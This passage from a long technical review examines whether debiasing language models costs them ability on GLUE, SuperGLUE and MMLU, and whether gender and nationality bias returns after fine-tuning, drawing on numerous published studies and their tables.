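The shuffled models contained more information about word order than Sinha and colleagues intended. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, point out that the shuffling moved whole words, so the tokens within each word stayed together in order. Short sentences also kept some neighbouring words together by chance. Ravishankar and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 2,000 pairs of vectors to tell which of two words came first. Its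 accuracy was 66% with a shuffled model, 82% with the normal one, and 50% with a model that had no information about position.

They also found tasks that reveal more of the damage. With CoLA excluded, the shuffled model scored 3.3 points below the unshuffled one on GLUE, but 8.1 points below it on a group of tasks, mostly from SuperGLUE, that depend more on context. On ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension task, the shuffled model's F1 score was 61.1, compared with 73.5 for the unshuffled model. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to, the scores were 55.7% and 62.9%, with chance at 50%. The gap was less than two points on two other SuperGLUE tasks, so a harder benchmark does not necessarily reveal more.

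GPT-2's SuperGLUE score hardly changed under any of the debiasing methods that Drechsel and Herbold tested. If debiasing did serious damage that GLUE misses, one would expect SuperGLUE to detect some of it. The result is therefore evidence against that explanation, but only moderate evidence, because GPT-2 scored just 45 before debiasing.

Word order may be unusually easy to do without because it can often be inferred from the words themselves. In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021), reordering the input words lowered scores on nearly all GLUE tasks, but most of the loss disappeared when a language model first reconstructed the likely order. Gender is different, since nothing in "the doctor arrived" shows whether the doctor is a man. The reason for the shuffled models' success is also unsettled. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) tested them on word analogies, found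 small differences in both directions, and notes that the competing explanations "have yet to be widely validated".

### Pre-training on the task's own text

A model can also do well on GLUE after pre-training on very little text. Krishna and colleagues pre-trained a separate model on the text, without the labels, of each of ten datasets made for tasks such as classifying news or detecting paraphrases. They used the small version of ELECTRA, a model that learns by spotting which words in a text a second network has replaced. After fine-tuning on the labels of the same dataset, these models beat the standard ELECTRA on seven of the ten, although the standard model was pre-trained on 10 to 500 times as much text.

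They then fine-tuned the same models on GLUE, leaving out WNLI:

| Text used for pre-training | Size | GLUE |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0 | 53.20 |
| News articles | 27 MB | 74.30 |
| MNLI sentences | 65 MB | 78.28 |
| Answers from Yahoo's question site | 461 MB | 79.53 |
| Amazon product reviews | 1,427 MB | 66.14 |
| Books and Wikipedia (standard model) | about 16 GB | 79.43 |

The Yahoo answers were as useful as a corpus more than thirty times larger, and training on 27 megabytes of news gave 80% of the standard model's gain over random weights. A model can evidently lack most of the knowledge in books and Wikipedia without losing many points on GLUE.

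The Amazon result shows that GLUE is sensitive to some differences in pre-training, since 1.4 gigabytes of reviews gave only half the gain. The GLUE score also fell from 78.28 to 62.80 when Krishna and colleagues shuffled the MNLI sentences, separating those that belonged together. They caution that larger corpora may still provide useful knowledge, which very large models seem to rely on when they do tasks without fine-tuning. Their models were also small, with 14 million weights, about an eighth as many as BERT.

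### How large a hidden loss could be

A steady GLUE score still limits how much damage to gendered examples could go unnoticed. Kaneko and colleagues counted female words in an average of 30% of a task's examples. If debiasing harmed only those examples, a loss of 3.3 points on them would lower the GLUE average by one point. Drechsel and Herbold's margins of error were between one and two points, so they could hide a loss of roughly three to seven points on female-word examples, but not a loss of twenty. For examples with occupations, which make up 15% of a task on average, the hidden loss could be about twice as large. If loose matching inflated either count, the hidden loss could be larger still.

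The average also hides changes that cancel out. On QQP, Krishna and colleagues' model pre-trained on the task's own text scored 90.7%, and the standard model scored 90.3%. But on 8.9% of the examples, one model was right and the other wrong, compared with about 5% for two copies of either model. A debiased model with an unchanged score could also be getting different examples right. Researchers could detect such a shift without new test examples by counting the answers that change and comparing that number with the count for two fine-tuned copies of the original model.

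## Does the bias return with the ability?

If fine-tuning restores what debiasing removed, it could restore the stereotypes along with the useful information. A projection deletes both from the same directions, so a model that learns to compensate for it might recover both. Meade and colleagues measured bias only in the pre-trained models, before fine-tuning, so their survey doesn't show whether this happens.

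### Bias on three tasks

In their 2022 study, Kaneko and colleagues debiased seven masked models (four versions of BERT, two of RoBERTa and one of ALBERT) with context debiasing, CDA and dropout. They then fine-tuned the originals and the debiased versions on three tasks, each with its own extrinsic measure of gender bias:

- **BiasBios:** The model predicts a person's occupation from a short biography. The bias score is the gap between how often it recognises women's occupations and men's.
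- **STS-bias:** The model rates how similar two sentences are. It should find "A nurse is walking" as similar to "A man is walking" as to "A woman is walking".
- **NLI-bias:** "The accountant ate a bagel" neither implies nor contradicts "The man ate a bagel", and the same holds for "The woman ate a bagel". The bias score is the difference in how often the model gets the two versions right.

All three methods lowered bias on the intrinsic measures. After fine-tuning, the debiased models were generally less biased than their originals on STS-bias but more biased on the other two tasks. Relearning cannot explain the extra bias, because restoring what debiasing removed would at most return a model to its original level of bias.

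Kaneko and colleagues also used Kendall's tau to compare how the intrinsic and extrinsic measures ranked all 28 models. Tau is 1 if two measures order every pair of models the same way, −1 if they always disagree, and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. The table gives tau before and after fine-tuning. CrowS-Pairs and AULA are alternatives to StereoSet that score stereotyped sentences differently.

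| Intrinsic measure | BiasBios | STS-bias | NLI-bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | −0.02 / 0.24 | 0.53 / 0.38 | 0.22 / 0.21 |
| CrowS-Pairs | −0.17 / −0.17 | −0.08 / 0.12 | 0.16 / 0.05 |
| AULA | −0.20 / 0.11 | 0.24 / 0.13 | 0.30 / 0.17 |

Only 0.53, 0.38 and 0.30 are statistically significant. Even 0.53 means the two measures agree on just 77% of pairs. A good score on StereoSet is therefore weak evidence of how biased a model will be on a task.

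### Bias from texts and bias from labels

Kaneko and colleagues trace the returning bias to two sources in the task data. The text itself can express a stereotype, as in a sentence calling all Muslims terrorists. A label can also add a stereotype to harmless text. For example, labelling the pair "A nurse is walking" and "A woman is walking" as an entailment teaches the model that nurses are women.

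They say that models learn the bias in texts through the masking objective, that is, by predicting hidden words in those texts. But they fine-tuned their models to predict labels, not hidden words. With that training, a biased text can affect the weights only by helping to predict a label, for example because most biographies labelled "surgeon" describe men. Other models are fine-tuned to predict hidden words, and Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) propose a debiasing method for them in *RobustDebias* because, they write, standard training often amplifies social biases.

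Kaneko and colleagues counted gendered words as evidence that the fine-tuning data affect bias. MNLI, the training data for NLI-bias, has 2.5 masculine words for every feminine one, compared with 1.7 in BiasBios and 1.6 in STS-B. The datasets rank in the same order by how many models became more biased. However, two rankings of three datasets would match by chance one time in six, and the datasets also rank in this order by size, so the comparison can't separate the effect of biased data from that of longer training.

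### What a rising curve can show

Kaneko and colleagues measured bias in BERT-base and RoBERTa-large every 500 fine-tuning steps, up to step 5,500. Bias rose on all three tasks in the debiased models, and they conclude that these models relearned it. But bias also rose in the models without debiasing.

One would expect the gender gap to widen in any model learning these tasks. Before training, a classifier choosing among 28 occupations guesses more or less at random, so it recognises female surgeons about as rarely as male ones and the gap is near zero. It can favour men only once it has learned to recognise surgeons.

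The evidence for relearning has to come from the difference between the debiased model and its original. These invented bias scores show two ways in which a debiased model's curve could rise:

| Steps | Original | Debiased, effect lost | Debiased, effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 2,000 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| 5,500 | 14 | 14 | 7 |

Both debiased curves rise throughout. In the third column, the gap from the original grows to five points and then closes, as expected from relearning. In the last column, the gap keeps growing, so debiasing has permanently halved the bias.

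Kaneko and colleagues compare debiased models with their originals and report that the effect of debiasing gradually shrinks during fine-tuning. They also report that some debiased models scored higher for bias than their originals even early in fine-tuning, so these models had no reduction in bias to lose.

The curves also cover very different amounts of training. At the batch sizes tested, 5,500 steps amount to at least 15 passes through STS-B but less than one through MNLI.

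### Bias reduction that carried over

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on one task while reducing its bias, then replaced the classifier and fine-tuned the model on another task without debiasing. For hate speech, they penalised the model for relying on group names such as "muslim". For gender, they trained the encoder so that another classifier could not predict gender from its vectors. For toxic tweets, they tried both methods, and the table gives the results of the second.

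Their most useful control is a model that went through both rounds of fine-tuning with no debiasing in either:

| Second task and bias measure | Second task only | Both tasks, no debiasing | Both tasks, debiased on the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on Gab: uneven false alarms across groups (lower is better) | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 |
| The same model: accuracy on harmless news sentences | 72.1 | 66.7 | 75.3 |
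| Hate speech on Stormfront: uneven false alarms | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| The same model: accuracy on harmless news sentences | 73.1 | 77.0 | 81.2 |
| Toxic tweets: accuracy on tweets in African American English | 78.8 | 79.0 | 81.2 |
| Pronoun resolution: gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences (lower is better) | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 |

In every row, the debiased model was less biased than the control. Its task scores were never more than 0.3 points below those of a model trained on the second task alone. But the benefit of debiasing is often smaller than it looks. On Gab, the unevenness in false alarms fell by 7.8 points in total, but 6.0 of those came from the extra task rather than the debiasing. Judging by the reported standard deviations, only two of the six differences from the control, those on the news sentences for Stormfront and on the tweets, exceed twice their standard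 error. On pronouns, the debiased model was more biased than one that had skipped the first task.

Another experiment by Jin and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much of the reduction survives. They split some datasets in half, debiased a model on one half and then fine-tuned it normally on the other. On biographies, debiasing during the final round lowered the gap between men and women from 13.8 to 9.6 points. Debiasing only in the earlier round left a gap of 12.0 points, compared with 12.6 for the control. If debiasing was equally effective at first in both cases, about a seventh of the reduction survived. The same calculation for false alarms on Gab gives nearly half.

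Kaneko and colleagues reply that Jin and colleagues tested one model and two datasets, both about gender stereotypes. They are right about the model, but Jin and colleagues used six datasets and three kinds of bias. The objection is fairer for gender alone, where the results are weakest. Kaneko and colleagues also say Jin and colleagues claim that fine-tuning leaves debiased models unaffected, but Jin and colleagues wrote only that the effect is "partially preserved".

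The two studies also debiased their models differently. Kaneko and colleagues used general news text, while Jin and colleagues used a task that often resembled the later fine-tuning task. If a model has learned not to treat "muslim" as a sign of hate speech on one website, that training can also help on another.

Jin and colleagues froze the encoder in three of their settings, which should have kept bias low if fine-tuning brought it back by undoing changes to the encoder. Freezing reduced bias on Gab but increased it on Stormfront and on the tweets, where accuracy on African American English fell from 81.2% to 64.8%. They suggest that a frozen encoder has less capacity to adapt, so the classifier relies on simple but misleading cues.

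### Bias without pre-training

A model that is biased after fine-tuning may have learned that bias from the task rather than recovered it. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* by fine-tuning a RoBERTa with random weights, which had no earlier bias to recover. It reached 80.4% accuracy at classifying biographies by occupation, compared with 86.3% for the pre-trained model. Its bias across the 28 occupations still correlated at 0.93 with the pre-trained model's, so most of that pattern evidently comes from the biographies.

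Steed and colleagues also applied SentenceDebias before fine-tuning, multiplying the part it subtracts by a factor $\gamma$ to vary its strength. Bias after fine-tuning hardly changed at any strength, and at $\gamma = 50$ its pattern correlated at 0.96 with that of the model without debiasing. They saw roughly the same bias at $\gamma = 1$, which is better evidence that fine-tuning restores what was removed, because only $\gamma = 1$ deletes the component along the bias subspace. The scaled subtraction multiplies each component there by $1-\gamma$, so at $\gamma = 50$ the component becomes 49 times larger and changes sign, leaving the gender information fully available to later training.

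A regression compared how well the pre-trained model's bias and the task data predicted the final bias. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of women in an occupation in the task data was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of women's to men's recognition rates. The pre-trained model's bias had a much smaller association, in the opposite direction to the one expected if bias carried over.

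Pre-training still matters when the task data contain no identity terms. In a second task, detecting toxic comments, Steed and colleagues removed all identity terms, such as "gay", from the training comments. The pre-trained model's pattern of false alarms remained almost the same, with a correlation of 0.93, while the correlation fell to 0.09 in the model with random weights. The pre-trained model had presumably learned from web text that such words often appear in insults.

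### Retraining only the classifier

Bias can also return without any change to the encoder. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa on biographies they had altered to reduce bias. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on the original biographies. Their bias score here is the correlation between the recognition gap in each occupation and the share of women in it, so 0 is ideal.

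They also measured how easily a classifier could extract gender from the encoder's vectors:

| Biographies used for fine-tuning | Extractability of gender | Bias | Bias with new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by repeating examples | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Balanced by dropping examples | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

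Dropping examples seemed to work best with the first classifier, but about 80% of the improvement disappeared with the new one. The encoder still contained nearly as much gender information as before, and the first classifier had learned not to use it. Removing gendered words took more of that information out of the encoder, and bias barely rose afterwards, although it had not fallen much at first.

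Whether the bias returns depends on how it is measured. In the model debiased by dropping training examples, bias rose only from 1.22 to 1.32 on a test of whether predicted occupations are equally reliable for both genders. The model trained on the original data scored 9.70. In pronoun resolution, more than half of the improvement from adding swapped sentences remained with the new classifier.

The experiment by Orgad and colleagues shows that the return of bias doesn't prove an encoder has relearned anything. They debiased during fine-tuning, however, so their experiment doesn't show what happens to a model debiased beforehand.

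### Studies of newer models

Recent evidence gives more reason to expect debiasing can last. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) debiased versions of Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Phi-3 by training them on questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan, and penalising any difference between the probabilities of "women" and "men". A further penalty kept the models close to their original behaviour on neutral prompts.

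Arzaghi and colleagues then used the models for decisions about credit, employment and income, both as frozen encoders and after fine-tuning. Decisions became fairer in most settings without a significant loss of accuracy. They chose which version of each fine-tuned model to keep by accuracy, not fairness. However, their method balances two answers instead of deleting a direction, so its success doesn't show that the effect of a projection would last through fine-tuning.

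Research on unlearning offers a way to tell recovery from new learning. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) erased logical clauses from neural networks and then fine-tuned the networks on unrelated clauses. The erased knowledge could re-emerge even though it was not in the new data. The paper compares the change in weights during fine-tuning with the change that would undo the erasure, and finds them almost parallel. The same comparison would work for CDA and dropout debiasing, but not for INLP or SentenceDebias, which leave the weights unchanged.

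### Accuracy and bias in the same runs

Jin and colleagues measured task scores and bias in the same fine-tuned models, but did not test a projection. Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) tested one, SentenceDebias, in *How Far Can It Go?* They fine-tuned BERT-large to predict occupations and to detect toxic comments. They measured bias by the gap in recognition rates between men and women, and by how much the predicted probability changes, on average, when the gendered words in a text are swapped.

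| Model | Accuracy, women / men | Recognition gap | Change after swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, original BERT | 98.4% / 98.2% | 0.135 | 0.051 |
| Biographies, SentenceDebias | 98.3% / 98.2% | 0.132 | 0.007 |
| Comments, original BERT | 89.6% / 93.4% | 0.044 | 0.116 |
| Comments, SentenceDebias | 89.8% / 92.6% | 0.074 | 0.069 |

On biographies, the debiased model matched the original in accuracy and in its recognition gap, but swapping "he" and "she" had only about a seventh of the effect it had on the original. Fine-tuning mostly did not rebuild the gender signal in a direction that the projection keeps, although it could have. The model could evidently predict occupations without that signal, which favours the limited-damage explanation. On comments, the effect of swapping fell by only 40%, so more of the signal may have returned, or the projection may have missed more of it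 from the start.

The recognition gap can persist because men's and women's biographies differ in more than pronouns. Tokpo and colleagues also found that, after SentenceDebias, a classifier could still tell with 76% accuracy whether words such as "nurse" and "engineer" were stereotypically female or male, compared with 78% before debiasing.

These results separate accuracy from one kind of bias, but they don't show lost ability returning. In Meade and colleagues' survey, SentenceDebias hardly affected BERT-base's language modelling, so BERT-large may have lost little ability. GPT-2 would be a better subject, since the same method doubled its perplexity. Researchers could fine-tune the original and debiased versions side by side and measure accuracy and bias every few dozen steps. If the gap in accuracy closed while the gap in bias remained, ability would have returned without the bias. Training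 a third model from random weights would show how much accuracy and bias the task data can produce on its own. No published study seems to have tracked both measures during fine-tuning in a model that had clearly lost ability.

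## What happens when a debiased model is used without fine-tuning

Most large language models now answer prompts without training on the particular task. A fine-tuned GLUE score is a poor guide to this kind of use, because fine-tuning gives a debiased model a new output layer and lets it adapt. A prompted model keeps its old output layer, so any mismatch between that layer and the projected vectors remains.

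Perplexity measured before fine-tuning describes the debiased model as it is used here, and small drops in the probability of each token compound when a model writes text. SentenceDebias more than doubled GPT-2's perplexity, making each token of ordinary text about 2.2 times less probable on average and a ten-token passage about 2,300 times less probable. But a model whose probabilities have shifted may still rank the right answer first, so task tests are needed to tell whether debiasing harms its answers.

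### LLaMA on GLUE and SuperGLUE

Drechsel and Herbold ran such a test on LLaMA-3.2-3B, which has about three billion weights, and on its instruction-following version. They scored both by prompting alone, which they did not do with their five smaller models. They left out STS-B because it asks for a number instead of a choice, and skipped CDA and dropout because retraining LLaMA would have taken too much computation.

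For gender, the results for the basic LLaMA model were:

| Method | What it changes | Stereotype score | LM score | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.44 | 92.42 | 45.86 | 54.46 |
| SentenceDebias | Vectors | 66.53 | 92.46 | 47.18 | 54.12 |
| INLP | Vectors | 66.61 | 91.95 | 45.73 | 49.57 |
| RLACE | Vectors | 69.74 | 92.47 | 46.03 | 42.97 |
| LEACE | Vectors | 69.47 | 92.47 | 46.17 | 42.93 |
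| GRADIEND | Weights | 69.21 | 92.18 | 46.88 | 50.97 |
| GRADIEND + INLP | Both | 60.03 | 91.53 | 46.88 | 45.49 |

The margins of error are about two points on both benchmarks.

Debiasing hardly changes LLaMA's GLUE score, but the score had little room to fall. It was 46 before debiasing, and random answers would average about 43 on these eight tasks. They would score 0 on CoLA, 33 on MNLI, 58 on MRPC (which Drechsel and Herbold score by F1) and 50 on each of the other five.

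Prompted scores can also change for reasons unrelated to ability. Drechsel and Herbold deliberately biased some versions of their models, and the instruction-following LLaMA scored 60.5 on GLUE when biased towards men, up from 49.1. A preference for men can hardly make a model better at grammar or paraphrase, so the new weights probably changed which answer the model gives when it is unsure. On MRPC, always answering "yes" earns an F1 score of 81 and always answering "no" earns 0, so a change in the default answer alone can move the eight-task average by ten points. Fine-tuning largely removes this problem by teaching a model how often each answer is right.

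### An 11.5-point loss

The drops were large on SuperGLUE, where LLaMA had more ability to lose. LEACE and RLACE each lowered its score by about 11.5 points, and INLP lowered it by 4.9. SuperGLUE averages eight tasks, so a drop of 11.5 points in the average is a total of 92 points across the tasks.

The collapse of a single task from a high score to zero would produce a loss of roughly that size. A decline to near-guesswork on every task would too, but a single collapse fits the other evidence better. LEACE and RLACE find their directions in different ways, but their losses are within 0.04 points of each other, as one would expect if both broke the same task. Neither method noticeably changed the LM score or the stereotype score, so the model's preferences among completions had barely shifted.

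The likeliest candidate is ReCoRD, in which the model reads a news article and picks the name that fills a gap in a sentence about it. Drechsel and Herbold report the smallest and largest margin of error for each task across all their evaluations, and the smallest for ReCoRD is 0.01 points. For a share $p$ of correct answers on $n$ examples, the margin is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

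With ReCoRD's 10,000 examples, a score of 90% has a margin of error of 0.59 points. A margin of 0.01 requires a score of practically 0% or 100%, so at least one model must have failed ReCoRD completely or solved it perfectly. A perfect score is hard to believe for models of this kind. The range of margins doesn't show which model this was, so linking the result to LEACE and RLACE is an inference.

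If the ReCoRD score did fall to zero, the cause was probably broken output or a scoring fault, such as answers in a form that the test software cannot match. Lost ability is an unlikely cause, because a model that understood nothing could still guess among the names in the article and would sometimes be right.

The other results also suggest that the loss is not a general effect of debiasing. INLP lowered LLaMA's score by less than half as much as RLACE did, even though INLP could delete up to 240 of the model's 3,072 dimensions and RLACE deleted a single direction. The instruction-following LLaMA has the same architecture, but lost only 0.05 points under RLACE and 0.72 under INLP. SentenceDebias changed the two models' scores by −0.34 and +0.49 points, well within the margins of error.

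This one model also distorts the averages in the paper's summary table. LEACE's mean SuperGLUE loss across all seven models is 1.71 points, but the basic LLaMA model accounts for 1.65 of that, and the other six lost almost nothing on average. Reading the mean as a fine-tuned result would therefore wrongly suggest that LEACE slightly damages models in general.

### A loss that appears only without fine-tuning

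GRADIEND's results fit the relearning explanation better. The method changes a model's weights, and without fine-tuning it lowered SuperGLUE scores by 3.5 points in the basic LLaMA model and by 5.1 in the instruction-following one. The 5.1-point loss is larger than the margins of error can explain. In the five fine-tuned models, GRADIEND raised scores by an average of 0.8 points, calculated by subtracting the two LLaMA results from the seven-model total.

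Fine-tuning may have repaired similar damage in the smaller models. But those models also differ from the LLaMA models in size, architecture and test procedure, and debiasing could lower a prompted score by changing how a model answers without reducing its ability. Testing GPT-2 or BERT by prompting would not show whether fine-tuning repaired them, because models that small mostly guess on these tasks. A better test would be to fine-tune the debiased LLaMA models and check whether the gap between them and the original models closes.

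After GRADIEND, both LLaMA models did worse on SuperGLUE but became better at predicting ordinary sentences, so low perplexity does not guarantee good answers. Drechsel and Herbold measured perplexity on 1,000 sentences without gendered words, taken from novels, and reported it as $1/(1+\mathrm{PPL})$. Their figures correspond to a drop in perplexity from about 9.5 to 8.6 for the basic model and from 12.7 to 10.6 for the instruction-following model. They had chosen the strength of the adjustment partly by this measure, which may explain some of the gain.

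### Removing attention heads and steering

*BiasGym* (Islam, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models on a benchmark on which the models score well above chance. The researchers tried to weaken stereotypes about nationalities, such as the idea that people from a certain country are always late, in instruction-following versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with three to nine billion parameters.

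Their method first makes a stereotype easier to locate. They add an invented word to the model's vocabulary and train only that word's vectors, using 500 short paragraphs about a fictional country whose people fit the stereotype. They then measure how strongly each attention head, a unit that passes information between tokens, pushes the model towards a stereotyped answer when the invented word appears in a question. From there, they reduce the bias in one of two ways:

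- **Removing heads:** They multiply the output of the most biased heads, usually 30 of them, by zero.
- **Steering:** They average the difference between the model's activations on unbiased and biased paragraphs, and add the resulting vector to one layer whenever the model runs.

Both interventions change the representations that the model computes. Neither retrains its existing weights, and no fine-tuning on a task follows.

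Another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, rated how stereotyped the answers were on a scale from 0 to 3. The average over the five models fell from 1.18 to 0.51 with either method. However, Islam and colleagues combined each method with a prompt that tells the model to avoid stereotypes, and a prompt of this kind alone lowered the average to 0.75, which is nearly two-thirds of the improvement.

To test general ability, they used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics:

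| Model | Original | Heads removed | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Removing heads lowered scores by an average of 2.2 percentage points, or about 3% of the original score. Llama-3.2-3B had the largest drop, which reduced its margin over random guessing (0.25 with four options per question) by about a seventh. Steering did not change any of the five models' scores to two decimal places.

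The steering result is good evidence that changing a model's representations can be nearly harmless even without later fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence that projection is nearly harmless, because steering adds the same vector to every input's representation and so preserves the differences between inputs at that layer, while projection removes some of them.

A steady MMLU score can also hide a fault that any user would notice. Islam and colleagues mention in an appendix that, with heads removed, Gemma and Mistral repeated themselves when they generated text at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model stick to its most probable words. The researchers raised the temperature to avoid this. Mistral had lost nothing on MMLU, which only requires choosing among four options, but removing the heads had harmed its ability to write a paragraph.

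Damage to the model may contribute to the apparent fall in bias. In a control experiment without the debiasing prompt, removing random heads lowered the average stereotype rating from 1.18 to 1.03. Removing the same number of heads chosen by the paper's method lowered it to 0.87, so almost half of that reduction came from disabling heads of any kind.

The same problem affects their comparison with BiasEdit and BiasUnlearn, two methods that alter a model's weights. For gender in Llama-3-8B, Islam and colleagues list these stereotype scores:

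| Method | Stereotype score |
|---|---|
| Original | 75.29 |
| BiasEdit | 44.73 |
| BiasUnlearn | 54.69 |
| Steering | 50.34 |
| Heads removed | 53.17 |

Steering comes closest to the ideal of 50, but the comparison includes no LM scores, so it is unclear whether lost language ability explains part of the improvement. The MMLU results don't show this either, because they come from the models debiased for nationality.

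### Fine-tuned and prompted scores in one table

Some studies put both kinds of score side by side. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, propose a method called HEIMAT that retrains a model's weights. They build sets of prompts that differ only in the group mentioned, and train the model to predict the same next words for all of them. If $p_1, \dots, p_n$ are the model's predicted distributions for the prompts in a set and $\bar{p}$ is their average, the loss is

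$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, \bar{p})$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For example, suppose a model can continue a sentence only with "nurse" or "doctor", and gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 after "woman" but 0.2 and 0.8 after "man". The average is 0.5 for each word and the loss is 0.19. It falls to zero when the two distributions match.

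Nothing in this loss rewards accurate prediction. A model that ignored its prompt and always produced the same distribution would also reach zero, so a separate test of ability is essential. Lan and colleagues used GLUE, and state in a caption that they tested LLaMA-2 by prompting but fine-tuned the other models:

| Model | How they tested it | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Fine-tuned | 79.24 | 79.09 |
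| ALBERT | Fine-tuned | 78.42 | 79.67 |
| TinyBERT | Fine-tuned | 76.28 | 76.25 |
| GPT-2 medium | Fine-tuned | 73.21 | 72.68 |
| LLaMA-2 | Prompted | 52.31 | 52.00 |

They conclude that the method preserves language understanding in all of these models, but only the last row bears on prompted use.

LLaMA-2's loss of 0.3 points is weaker evidence of limited damage than it seems, given its scores on individual tasks. Before debiasing, it had an F1 score of 31.4 on QQP and an accuracy of 44.5% on WNLI, both below what random answers would earn, so neither task could reveal much lost ability. Its MNLI accuracy of 88.8% is hard to believe, since it beats the fine-tuned BERT's 84.8%, while LLaMA-2 scored only 59.3% on RTE, which also tests entailment. MNLI accounts for the whole decline, as it fell by 2.5 points while the average of the other eight tasks rose by 0.1.

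The most credible prompted result may be the one on SST-2, where LLaMA-2 scored well above chance and fell only from 75.7% to 75.4% after debiasing. This supports the claim that debiasing does little damage, but only on one task.

### Debiasing by prompt

Debiasing a model by instructing it to avoid stereotypes changes neither its weights nor its output layer, so the model has nothing to relearn. In *The Gaps between Pre-train and Downstream Settings in Bias Evaluation and Debiasing* (2025), Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin tested whether this method reduces a model's abilities less than retraining does. They used eight small LaMini models, which other researchers had trained to follow instructions by having them imitate a larger model.

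They compared two ways of retraining the weights, CDA and a version of context debiasing applied to all layers, with two kinds of prompt. One prompt only asks for an unbiased answer, and the other also gives examples that contradict gender stereotypes. A method that barely reduces bias will do little harm, so they selected retrained models whose bias scores were within 0.005 of the prompted model's.

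When prompting and retraining reduced bias equally, prompting lowered performance less on all three tasks: answering exam questions about a text, judging entailment, and finding what a pronoun refers to. The prompted models' internal vectors also stayed closer to the original models'. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was 0.73 to 0.87 with prompts and 0.51 to 0.66 after retraining. Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin take this as support for the view that retraining loses useful information from pre-training, but a vector can change direction without losing information, so similarity alone doesn't show that.

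They also found that intrinsic bias measures correlated more strongly with bias on tasks when they prompted the models (0.29 to 0.44) than when they fine-tuned them (−0.02 to 0.25). But with only eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so none of these is significant on its own. The models are also tiny, with at most 256 million weights, and the comparison includes no projection method.

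Prompting can also fail to reduce bias. Islam and colleagues tested stereotypes that their method had not targeted. Prompting the model a second time to remove bias from its answer raised the average stereotype rating from 0.42 to 0.69, while steering lowered it to 0.03.

A debiased model can lose language ability even when its weights are unchanged. Self-Debias runs a model with and without a prefix that encourages bias, then lowers the probability of words that the prefix made more likely. Fine-tuned GLUE scores cannot assess this method. When Drechsel and Herbold applied it to gender bias, the LM score fell from 92.4 to 61.3 in the base LLaMA model and from 92.2 to 59.5 in the instruction-following one. Both lost about three-quarters of their margin above chance, the largest LM losses in the gender results, while GPT-2 lost only 2.5 points.
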